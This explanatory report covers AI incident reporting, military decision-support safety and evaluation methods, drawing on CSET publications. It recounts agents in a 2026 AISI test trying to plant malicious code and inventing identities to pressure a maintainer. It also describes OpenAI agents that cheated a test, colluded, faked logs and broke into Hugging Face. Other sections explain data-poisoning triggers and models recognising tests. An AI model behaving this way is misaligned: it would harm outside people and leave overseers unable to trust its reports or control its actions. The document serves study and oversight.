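Two incidents in July 2026 can be used to test these rules. The first began as a routine cybersecurity test at Britain's AI Security Institute. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs involving seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

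In the second, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a research model OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

CSET's form would look roughly like this:

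| Field | UK AISI test | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Near miss | Incident |
| Type of harm | None found; possible damage to software and its users | Economic and property harm: stolen credentials and private data |
| Causes | Persistent agent, faulty task instructions, open internet access | Cheating on very hard tasks, security flaws, agents that worked together without permission |
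| Dates | July 25–28 | July 9–13 for the attack on outside systems |
| Existing safeguards | Isolated machines, general security monitoring, human code review | Isolation from the internet, with other safeguards reduced |
| Organizations responsible | UK AISI as operator, Anthropic and OpenAI as developers | OpenAI in every role |
| Affected parties | GitHub, the project's maintainers and others | Hugging Face and the holders of accounts on other services |
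| Response | Stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, notified GitHub | Hugging Face removed the intruders; OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the model |

The fields for safeguards and response work well. They show that UK AISI relied on a stranger's good judgment and that OpenAI was running very capable models with reduced protection. The date field also works, but it needs a rule about what to measure. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the recovered attack lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. Inside OpenAI, the unauthorized activity had started in May.

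Other fields in CSET's form assume a product in ordinary use. They cover whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out, which makes sense for a welfare program, but Hugging Face wasn't using the agents and had nothing to opt out of. The technical documents are also a problem, because a published description of Mythos 5 would not describe the version UK AISI tested with filters off, and an unreleased research model may have no such document. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon justified gathering reports by pointing out how much people learn about AI after deployment, but the dangerous behavior in July occurred during testing.

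Severity is harder to record for a near miss. Dixon and Frase want an estimate of how many people suffered harm, and in the UK AISI case that number may be zero. The more useful number is how many people would have run the malicious code if the maintainer had approved it.

The form also has no field for whether an agent exceeded its instructions, concealed its actions or resisted attempts to stop it. An official could record these facts under "technical factors", but they would be recorded alongside ordinary malfunctions and would be hard to search for later. Neither brief discusses loss of control. California's law covers it, but only where someone dies or is injured.

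### Would anyone have had to report them?

CSET's definitions would make both events reportable if the law covered testing organizations as well as developers. The laws in force are much less likely to require reports of either.

A California official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. Most of the law's definition of an incident doesn't apply because nobody died or was injured. The deception clause comes closer to applying, since the agents faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking skill, not deception. But the state would also have to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

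In Europe, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but the duty to report begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and the main model behind this attack was never released. The Next Web points out this gap in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, though the report in that headline concerns a separate case involving OpenAI's agents.

Reporting the earlier incidents might have mattered more than reporting the attack faster. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5 the company declared a security incident after agents had overloaded an internal service, then fixed the immediate problems and resumed testing. If a 15-day deadline had started at the end of May, an outside agency would have received a report more than three weeks before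 the attack on Hugging Face. But an official might have classified the May events as a hazard, and reporting hazards would be voluntary under CSET's proposal.

### Cost, secrecy, liability and silence

Reporting takes time, and an agency that receives too many reports may overlook the important ones. Dixon and Frase reply that the government should limit mandatory reports by type of harm, scale and organization, and keep hypothetical risks out of the system. This is sensible, but they leave setting those limits to later work. They also don't explain how to count connected events. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the intruders, most of which failed. One report on the whole campaign would be far more useful than thousands of separate ones.

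Companies may also fear that reporting will expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Dixon and Frase acknowledge this risk, particularly for automatic recorders, and say the government must address it to avoid pushback, but they don't say how. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and lets companies redact what they call trade secrets even in copies for legislators, according to CalMatters (2025). These rules protect companies, but they also keep the reports from the independent researchers whom CSET wanted to help. Starting in 2027, the emergency office will publish its own report on incidents.

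The briefs discuss liability least. The 2025 brief mentions that some systems let reporters stay anonymous, but neither brief proposes protecting people who report their own mistakes. By contrast, aviation's voluntary system typically gives workers limited immunity and sends their confidential reports to NASA, a neutral party, as *AI incident reporting* explains. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Dixon and Frase describe this system but don't mention the immunity, which may be the feature most worth copying. They also want reports to be used to hold companies accountable, but people are less candid when a report may lead to punishment. Their separate channels could ease this conflict if the government protected employees who reported near misses but fined companies that hid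 serious incidents.

To counter underreporting, CSET proposed requiring incident reports and letting outsiders supply what those reports leave out. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

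A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it didn't know whose model was behind it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI's own alarm came three days later, and OpenAI connected its model to the intrusion on July 20. This is good evidence for CSET's hybrid reporting proposal, because the victim knew about the attack before the developer did.

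The case for an independent investigator is also stronger after July. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident, but limited them to events between June 26 and July 13. According to Mission Local, the groups also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the security failures. An agency modeled on the NTSB could have examined both, as well as the warnings in May.

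## How does CSET treat AI safety in the armed forces?

CSET's military work deals mostly with *decision-support systems*, software that gathers reports, images and sensor readings and turns them into maps, warnings, target lists or suggested plans. A person still makes the decision, at least formally. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. In 2022 a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it for targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount in *Beyond Targeting* (2026). US forces have also used decision-support systems in the war against Iran, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

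The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover AI decision support software. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this software has escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly presume that a human remains in charge. CSET's military publications question that presumption but also favor wider use of the technology.

### Models and data that an enemy can corrupt

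In wartime, adversaries try to make AI software fail. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) sorts their attacks by what they damage. An attack on *integrity* makes a model give wrong answers, an attack on *confidentiality* extracts information from it, and an attack on *availability* slows or stops it. Confidentiality matters to intelligence agencies because a model trained on classified material may reveal some of it to someone who studies its answers.

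Like adversarial examples, *data poisoning* is an attack on integrity. The attacker plants a false pattern in the training data. Lohn imagines a program that learns from past orders how many supplies to send to each place. It learns from poisoned records that when more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, Syria should get only half its usual oil for tanks the next month. The attacker can then cause a shortage in Syria by arranging for extra screws to go to Kazakhstan.

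Engineers often can't patch such flaws, because a neural network stores a learned pattern across many weights that also do useful work. Lohn thought in 2020 that defenders were losing. The best developers have since improved a great deal, as Gray Swan's figure of 2.3 percent for hijacking Google's Gemini 4 Argon suggests. But an enemy can keep trying. If each round of attacks independently had a 2.3 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 rounds.

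Lohn therefore puts more hope in the design of the whole system, with spare components and a person who can step in. If an attacker can fool a camera model and a radar model 10 percent of the time each, and the failures are independent, both will fail only 1 percent of the time. This protection disappears if the models share a weakness.

Attackers could easily poison a model, because developers seldom build one from scratch. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes how developers download labeled data, pretrained models and code libraries that thousands of strangers have worked on. In one experiment, researchers made tiny changes to pictures of frogs, left every label correct, and produced a model that mistook planes for frogs. In another, a language model judged reviews normally unless they contained an odd letter pair such as "cf", which made it give the answer the attacker wanted. A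 buyer who tested the model on ordinary text would find nothing wrong, and the trigger could survive further training.

Lohn wants the government to list its most critical AI components, keep vetted copies of them, and set up teams to attack its own systems. There is now more evidence that public data can be tampered with. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, reports that the Russian-linked Pravda network placed manipulated material in open sources that developers may use for training text, including some language editions of Wikipedia. This confirms that there is a route for poisoning training data, but it doesn't establish that anyone has poisoned a military model.

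### Why a person in the loop may not help

A human check is useful only if the person is willing and able to disagree with the machine. *Trusted Partners* (2021), by CSET's Margarita Konaev, Tina Huang and Husanjot Chahal, considers both too much and too little trust in military AI. Soldiers repeat a bad system's mistakes if they trust it, but they also lose the benefits of a good system if they distrust it.

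*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) focuses on people trusting automated systems too much. This bias can lead an operator to do nothing because no alarm sounded, or to follow a wrong instruction from the system. The paper examines causes in the user, the technical design and the organization, with a case study for each.

Kahn and colleagues use Tesla's driver-assistance software as their case study on users. Jon McNeill, then the company's president, tested it in 2016 and admitted to missing exits while absorbed in emails and calls. After regulators examined nearly a thousand crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent warnings through a software update. Drivers received no training, only a written summary they could skip. The researchers recommend qualification standards for users, which an army can impose far more easily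 than a carmaker can.

Pilots have training that drivers lack, but bad design can still lead them to crash. Airbus sets hard limits that stop a pilot from flying the plane dangerously, while Boeing uses soft limits that a pilot can override. Kahn and colleagues consider both approaches safe if the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains any changes. Boeing didn't do so with the new software on the 737 MAX. On Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the plane amid so many warnings that they didn't recognize what was happening. Automation had also left them with little practice at flying in such conditions.

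The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air-defense systems that allow a comparison of the two services as organizations. Both systems can identify a threat and fire at it without human input, while a person watches and can stop them.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic mode by default | Several sailors help identify each aircraft, even in automatic mode |
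| Training | Rote drills, with an emphasis on fast reactions | Warnings that the equipment may be wrong |
| Worst failure discussed | Shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, killing three people | Shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people |
| What the machine reported | Wrong identification | Correct identification |

In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve the shot, and the operators approved it. They could formally refuse but had in effect let the machine decide. This is a small case of passive loss of control, and it happened without advanced AI. Michael Vane, an Army general, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic," according to Breaking Defense.

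The Navy's more skeptical culture didn't prevent the USS Vincennes from shooting down the airliner. Aegis showed the plane climbing and identified it as civilian, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. So an organization can train people to doubt a machine and still suffer a disaster when the machine is right.

The comparison is good evidence that doctrine and training affect how people use the same technology, but it can't show which service's approach is safer. Nobody has counted how many aircraft each system identified correctly, and Patriot crews facing ballistic missiles have very little time to check anything. Kahn and colleagues also write of Patriot's "consistent success" in the 1991 Gulf War, overlooking the battery that failed to intercept a Scud because the battery's clock had drifted.

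### When should a commander use such a system?

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) turns these lessons into questions for a commander considering a decision-support system. It focuses on the operational level of war, which includes moving supplies, coordinating units and choosing targets for artillery.

CSET's questions about *scope* cover what the system is for and whether anyone has tested it in similar conditions. A model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly in Russia or Germany. Predictions based on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, deserve more confidence than predictions about people. No amount of data will let a commander predict an enemy's next move with certainty, just as past coin tosses don't reveal the next one.

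The questions about *data* concern whether the training data support the system's conclusions. Some enemies hide well or plant false information, and some events are too rare to learn from. Suppose a tool monitors social media for signs of an uprising, and uprisings occur in 10 out of 10,000 district-weeks. If the tool detects 9 of the 10 and gives false alarms in 5 percent of the other district-weeks, about 500 of its warnings will be false and fewer than 2 in 100 will be real. A commander who heard only that the tool detects 90 percent of uprisings would greatly overestimate how reliable its warnings are.

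The third set of questions concerns *human-machine interaction*, including whether operators understand what the system can't do. Language models are a particular problem because their output includes confident-sounding errors and made-up reasons for recommendations, which can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

If a commander decides to use a system, they recommend five measures:

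- Set the time, place and conditions for its use, and withdraw it if conditions change.
- Train its operators, with formal examinations where lives are at stake.
- Recertify units frequently or continuously.
- Appoint a "responsible AI" officer, similar to a weapons safety officer.
- Record failures in a central repository and publish at least some of them.

The Navy already does something like the first with its Close-In Weapon System, a gun that can fire by itself only under strict conditions.

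These questions are better for ruling a system out than for approving one. They show why an uprising predictor is a poor basis for an attack, but they set no maximum error rate for a targeting aid. The measures also concern people and organizations rather than the technology, as Probasco and colleagues say. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack are design faults that operators can do little about once a system is in the field. It therefore calls for certification before the government awards a contract. That would be a useful addition, since a commander in the middle of a war can't easily send a system back.

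Some products also leave the operator less to decide. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that developers now advertise language-model systems that both analyze battlefield data and act on it. Early demonstrations showed a single chatbot identifying enemy units, proposing plans and sending commands to a drone. The report's concern is that operators will use such an assistant for tasks on which nobody has tested it. The report doesn't discuss whether the assistant might work against its operator's orders.

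### How a faulty system could start a war

A bad recommendation can do far more damage if a rival state reacts to it. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), one of CSET's first papers, Imbrie and Kania worried that the United States, China and Russia would rush untested systems into service, and that those systems would interact in ways nobody had predicted.

A 2023 brief on AI and military decision advantage by CSET's Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim describes three routes to escalation.

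In *accidental* escalation, an operation has effects that its planners didn't foresee. For example, a cyber unit might try to blind a rival's air-defense model by corrupting its data, and the damaged model might start labeling airliners as bombers. *Inadvertent* escalation begins with bad information. If a model trained on peacetime exercises mistakes a rival's routine troop rotation for preparations to invade, the military using it may mobilize, and the rival may then mobilize too.

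*Deliberate* escalation can occur without any wrong output. A government might discover during a crisis that someone has compromised the software it relies on to detect an attack. If it expects war and no longer knows whether its defenses will work, it may decide to strike while it still can.

An adversary usually can't tell a malfunction from an attack. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* describes how Payne's war-game study with AI models built this problem into its rules. The game sometimes replaced a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

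The danger of an accidental launch depends on when it happens. Suppose the daily chance of one is 1 in 1,000. In a calm year, the daily chance of a deliberate attack might be 1 in 10,000, so a launch would be about ten times as likely to be an accident as an attack. In a crisis, the chance of a deliberate attack might rise to 1 in 100. A launch would then be about ten times as likely to be an attack, even though the software was just as reliable. A system like Arnold and Toner's fictional Global Eye is therefore most dangerous in a crisis, which is also when leaders most want to use it.

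Hoffman and Kim see a dilemma for leaders, who turn to AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield but face new uncertainty because the AI may fail. They would limit AI to narrow questions, have humans judge an enemy's intentions, and consider excluding AI from some areas. They also want senior officials to take part in testing so that these officials can recognize failures.

These remedies work best if rivals adopt them too. CSET's op-ed *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* proposes adding AI safety to existing talks on nuclear and cyber issues, since armed forces tend to assume the worst about one another. The evidence for all of this is weaker than the evidence on automation bias. CSET can point to real false alarms and mistaken shootdowns, but not to a war that a machine-learning system started. The case for precautions rests on how bad such a war would be, because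 nobody has a good estimate of how likely it is.

### Where safety and military advantage part

CSET's military publications mostly present safety as part of effectiveness, which is right up to a point. A targeting aid that mistakes allies for enemies is both unsafe and ineffective. An enemy can exploit an insecure model, and soldiers may refuse to use a system that keeps failing. In these cases, even an armed force that cares only about winning has reason to pay for safety.

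Speed is harder to reconcile with safety. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to extend the gains from Maven to ammunition supply and to the planning of air missions, which now takes 72 hours. They also warn that capable software may tempt leaders to leave too few people and too little time for difficult judgments. For example, 20 reviewers who each work 10 hours a day could spend four hours of working time checking each of 50 proposed targets. If software raised the number of targets to 1,000, they would have 12 minutes to catch a mistake in each one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope that software will free people from clerical work to concentrate on judgment, but that happens only if commanders use the saved hours for checking instead of for more strikes.

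An article in War on the Rocks warns of what psychologists call behavioral adaptation, the tendency to take more risks with technology that people believe is safe. This can undermine even real improvements in software. If a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and alert operators catch 9, one gets through. A better system might make only 4 errors, but if its operators have relaxed and catch just one, three get through.

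Probasco and colleagues want armed forces to publish some reports of AI failures, partly so that a rival is more likely to believe that a future malfunction was an accident. But the rival could learn from a detailed report how to cause the same malfunction. The owner of ordinary software can patch a flaw before disclosing it. If Lohn is right that many flaws in machine learning can't be patched, an enemy could use the information for much longer. A compromise would be to publish what happened and who was affected but keep the technical trigger secret. That would help with public trust and diplomacy, but would be less useful to other engineers trying to avoid the fault.

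A country may also benefit from flaws in its rivals' systems. Lohn points out that American attacks on hostile AI could be useful and might even discourage rivals from fielding dangerous weapons, but concludes that the benefits often don't outweigh the drawbacks. Imbrie and Kania write that cooperating with China or Russia to make their systems more reliable would lower the risk of an accident, but could also help them deploy better weapons sooner. This help seems most worthwhile for systems whose failure could start a war, such as missile warning, and least worthwhile for those that simply make an army more lethal.

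The armed forces also face pressure to field systems quickly. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes battlefield tools that arrive within months or even weeks of becoming technically possible, ahead of doctrine, training and oversight. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also favors speed, and CSET has become more favorable to it. In 2019 Imbrie and Kania worried about a rush to deploy, but in July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco urged the Pentagon to break through bureaucratic barriers to data and to try new tools in command centers during real operations. Real use reveals faults that laboratory tests can't, and ammunition supply is a sensible place to start. But some of a tool's faults will then appear during live operations, when they can hurt people.

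### Are commercial models fit for defense?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute (a research group critical of the AI industry), objects to the technology itself. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced established safety engineering with a looser standard of their own. Engineers of aircraft or nuclear plants first set a limit on risk based on how bad a failure would be, and must then produce evidence that the system stays below it. Foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) come with no such evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West think governments have accepted these models anyway because they fear losing an arms race, and that doing so weakens the security they are trying to protect.

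*Mind the Gap* (2024), an earlier paper by Khlaaf, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, also objects to the data used to train these models. Companies use huge amounts of public material, including personal information, so an adversary could poison a model or extract what it has learned. The paper recommends keeping military systems separate from commercial foundation models.

CSET's work supports much of this. CSET acknowledges in its explainers that machine learning lacks the guarantees of older engineering. Lohn warned about shared data and models three years before *Mind the Gap*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also admit that there are generally no tools that automatically detect AI failures or warn operators when an output is likely to be wrong.

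CSET's publications suggest that a commander should judge how the whole system performs in a particular job, not the model alone. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would give language models only narrow roles, such as preparing versions of documents that can be shared with allies, which a trained person can check before they are sent. Ordinary scheduling software, similar to what delivery companies use, would handle much of the remaining work. They also point out that armed forces make terrible mistakes without AI, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. If a tool helped prevent such errors, refusing it because it falls short of aviation standards could lead to more deaths.

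This reply is convincing for paperwork and logistics, where a blanket ban would give up real benefits for little added safety. It is much weaker for targeting. To show that a tool does better than human staff, CSET would need error rates for both under wartime conditions, and its publications don't provide them. CSET's own research on automation bias also suggests that review by hurried staff is a poor substitute for evidence about the model. For decisions about whom to kill, Khlaaf's demand for proof before deployment is the more reasonable rule. Limiting a model to narrow uses also leaves some risk of poisoning, because a hidden trigger could work in a document tool too.

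### Who may set the limits?

Even if a model met every safety standard, there would still be the question of what the government may do with it. That question was central to the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

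In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

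An objection to autonomous weapons may be partly technical, since a model that can't tell soldiers from civilians shouldn't choose targets. Making models more reliable could weaken that objection, but it wouldn't answer an objection to mass surveillance. A system that identified every protester correctly would be more dangerous to civil liberties than one that made mistakes.

The government has a serious argument about authority, because voters can remove elected officials but not a company's managers, and an army can't plan around a supplier that might change a model's behavior during a war. Lohn's work partly supports this argument, because anyone who can alter a model upstream can affect every system built on it. But secretly changing a product is different from refusing in advance to sell it for a certain purpose. The developer may also know better than its customer where the model fails.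 If the customer will accept no restrictions, the developer can warn that a use is unsafe but can't prevent it.

CSET's military publications give little guidance on such a conflict. Probasco and colleagues leave it to commanders to decide when and where to use a system, within the rules of engagement and the law of war. That is enough for a general deciding whether a targeting aid is ready for use in a city, but it doesn't settle whether a supplier may refuse a lawful order, or what should happen when the law hasn't caught up with the technology, as with the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

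## How does CSET think an AI system can be shown to be safe enough?

Khlaaf wants proof of safety before armed forces use an AI model, which raises the question of what would count as proof. CSET researches how to assess AI systems, and in *Assessment*, its description of that work, it calls these systems "failure-prone, unreliable, and opaque".

In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Frase (2023) set out the plan for this research and argued that no single method can assess every kind of AI. For example, AI programs can diagnose car trouble, screen job applicants or advise senior officials. An accuracy score that satisfies a mechanic doesn't show whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly. Testers therefore have to begin with what a product does and who could be hurt if it fails.

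Showing that AI systems are safe enough is hard on a large scale. New software lets people with no technical training build AI systems, so there will soon be far more of them than experts can examine one by one. Frase wanted methods general enough to adapt to many systems but specific enough to show people what to fix. She thought that developing good standards could take decades. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't solve these problems.

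### Lessons from pacemakers and banks

In 2022, CSET and the Center for a New American Security held five workshop sessions to look for answers in older industries, with case studies on medical devices, banking, worker safety, cybersecurity and green buildings. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws the lessons for AI.

The most useful example comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes by risk and always requires tests of those in the highest class, such as pacemakers. The maker of a less risky device can get faster approval by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. But a manufacturer can make a series of small changes, each too minor to require a new review, until the product differs greatly from the one regulators first approved. Narayanan and colleagues call this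 "predicate creep". If each of ten updates raises a device's failure rate by 10 percent, the final version will fail about 2.6 times as often as the original.

The problem is worse for AI. Engineers can usually trace a medical device's risks to a known feature, such as an electric current above a certain strength. AI developers are much less able to predict what a change in training data or model size will do. An AI system can also become less safe without being changed, as Elendil did in the snow. For systems that affect people's safety or rights, Narayanan and colleagues therefore want government agencies to conduct a review at least once a year and after any significant change to the system or its use.

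They also want the Pentagon to change how it decides which systems to test most thoroughly. It has relied largely on cost and the type of purchase, with extra scrutiny for programs that cost more than about $3 billion to procure. This makes little sense for AI, because a cheap program can give a commander disastrous advice. They recommend new thresholds for AI but leave the Pentagon to set them.

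Bank regulators judge how dangerous a bank's collapse would be partly by its connections to other banks and by how easily others could take over its work. A power company could similarly ask how many of its operations rely on one AI model and what would replace that model if it failed. Banking also shows how companies respond to a flexible rule. When a global standard gave large banks a permitted range of debt, they typically chose the riskiest level allowed. A regulator who accepted AI failure rates between 0.1 and 1 percent should therefore expect many products close to 1 percent.

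Some of the other lessons are less convincing. Narayanan and colleagues propose publishing lists of companies and countries that handle AI unsafely, as an international body that fights money laundering does for countries with weak controls. Of the 98 countries that body had listed, 72 later made reforms and were removed. But some of them might have reformed anyway, and the lists work only because governments already agree on what good controls are, which they don't yet do for AI.

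### Testing a model and testing its use

A *safety evaluation* is a structured test of whether a model or system can or does behave dangerously. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* divides these tests into *model safety evaluations*, which cover only what a model produces, and *contextual safety evaluations*, which cover what happens when people use the model or when engineers connect it to other systems.

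Suppose officials worry that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. In a model evaluation, testers might ask it questions about laboratory methods and count the correct answers. A high score would show that the chatbot can supply the information, but an attacker might find the same information online. To learn whether the chatbot makes a difference, researchers can run an *uplift study*, in which some participants plan a task with the chatbot's help and others plan it without. The chatbot may let beginners do what only experts could do before, or let experts cause more harm than they could alone.

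The results of uplift studies can depend on participants' knowledge, creativity and even mood. CSET cites a RAND study from January 2024 in which participants' expertise affected the quality of their attack plans more than access to a language model did. That result applies to the models of the time, which were much weaker than today's. Uplift studies also measure only stand-ins for the real danger, such as the quality of a plan, because nobody in them builds a weapon.

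A high score can also mislead if developers tuned the model to do well on a popular test or if the test questions were in its training data. Passing a test therefore proves only that the model did acceptably well on certain tasks under certain conditions.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Even a well-designed test has statistical limits. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails no more than about 1 percent of the time, but they can't rule out a rate of, say, half a percent.

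Whether a 1 percent failure rate is safe enough depends on how people use the agent and how much harm a failure would do. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could fail 100 times a day and still be consistent with the test. This may be acceptable if it sorts email but not if it controls part of a power grid. When no trial fails, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show that an agent fails no more than once in a million tasks. If the agent failed once, they would need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1 percent limit.

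The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one ten times to get 300 trials. If the agent responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 would, and the limit rises from 1 percent to almost 10 percent.

Finally, the calculation assumes that real use resembles the test. If it doesn't, more trials of the same kind will measure the system's test performance more precisely without showing how safe it is in use. This is the strongest argument for CSET's view that testers should judge a system in the setting where it will be used.

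### What a red team can find

In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a system misbehave, as an attacker would. Developers across the industry use it, and some have written it into their safety policies. After a workshop in December 2024, CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) warned that people often treat it as a guarantee of safety. Red-teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but a test that finds none doesn't rule them out.

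The calculation above doesn't apply when a red team finds no problems. Testers deliberately look for weak points, so their attempts aren't a random sample of ordinary use. They aren't a random sample of attacks either, since a real attacker may have more time or better ideas.

The result of red-teaming also depends on what the team is trying to do. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares the exercise to testing a bank vault's security. A team with lockpicks and rope can show whether a burglar could get in, but not whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the door. Designers should therefore start with a *threat model*, a description of the system, its possible weaknesses, and the people and circumstances that could turn a weakness into harm.

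The same survey examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. More than half of those 18 used another AI model to judge the answers, and none provided a built-in way for people to do the scoring. The survey also found no discussion in the tools' documentation of how reliable the AI judges were.

This can badly distort the results when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful. An AI judge catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless answers, or about 20, for a total of 28, nearly three times the true number. If the developer then halves the number of harmful answers to 5, the judge's total will fall only to about 24, making the improvement look much smaller than it is.

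Most red teams also test a model separately from the system around it, according to CSET. This is somewhat inconsistent with the center's explainer, which classes red-teaming as a contextual evaluation. An office assistant that reads email is open to prompt injection, which testers would miss if they only chatted with the model. CSET therefore recommends testing whole systems where possible, repeating the tests over time, and releasing a model to a small group of users to see how they behave. It also suggests running the same attacks on a version without safeguards to show how much the safeguards contribute.

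It also suggests specifying what a model may do instead of listing everything it must not do. This seems especially useful for agents, because nobody can list every harmful action in advance. An agent that can only read a calendar and propose meeting times has far fewer ways to do damage than one with full access to a computer, even if both run on the same model.

Outsiders can't judge any of this from a statement that a model has "passed" red-teaming. CSET's Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 red-teamers for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, and the interviewees agreed that a report should cover the threat model, the methods, the harms testers produced, and information that would help fix the problems. Companies have some good reasons to keep details secret, since a full report could help attackers, but a buyer needs at least a summary of all four.

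### Do explanations help the people who read them?

If behavioral tests can't settle whether a system is safe, an explanation of its decisions might help, but only if the explanation is accurate and the reader understands it.

In February 2025 Mina Narayanan, Christian Schoeberl and Tim Rudner published *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a review of research papers on recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films or products. CSET chose these systems because they often come with explanations. The review distinguishes *correctness*, meaning that a system matches its designers' specifications, from *effectiveness*, meaning it works as intended in the real world. Researchers tested correctness far more often than effectiveness.

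The shares appear in Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*:

| Method | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Case studies | 88% |
| Comparisons with other systems | 63% |
| Surveys | 19% |
| Tests in operation | 4% |

A paper could use more than one method, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. In a case study, researchers might show that a film service explains a suggestion by saying that the viewer loves westerns. Even if that explanation looks sensible, the case study doesn't show whether viewers understand it or make better choices because of it. Researchers can ask viewers in a survey, but people may like an explanation that misleads them. A test in operation gives better evidence because researchers can measure what people do.

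CSET cautions that its findings may not apply to other kinds of AI, but a much larger review suggests that the problem is at least as bad elsewhere. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that almost no papers test claims of explainability on people. It covered more than 18,000 papers, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, while the earlier surveys it mentions covered between 23 and 300. CSET's figures may be higher partly because researchers can easily find people to judge film recommendations. The two reviews also used different criteria. Both support CSET's advice that governments invest in standards for evaluations and in staff who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one. Otherwise, a system could satisfy a law requiring it to be "explainable" even if its explanations help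 nobody.

### When a model recognizes the test

CSET's explainer compares a model that does well on a benchmark to a student who aces an exam without understanding the subject. Test results can also mislead when a model can tell a test from real use, because it may behave better when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it is now more common for models to be able to tell the difference.

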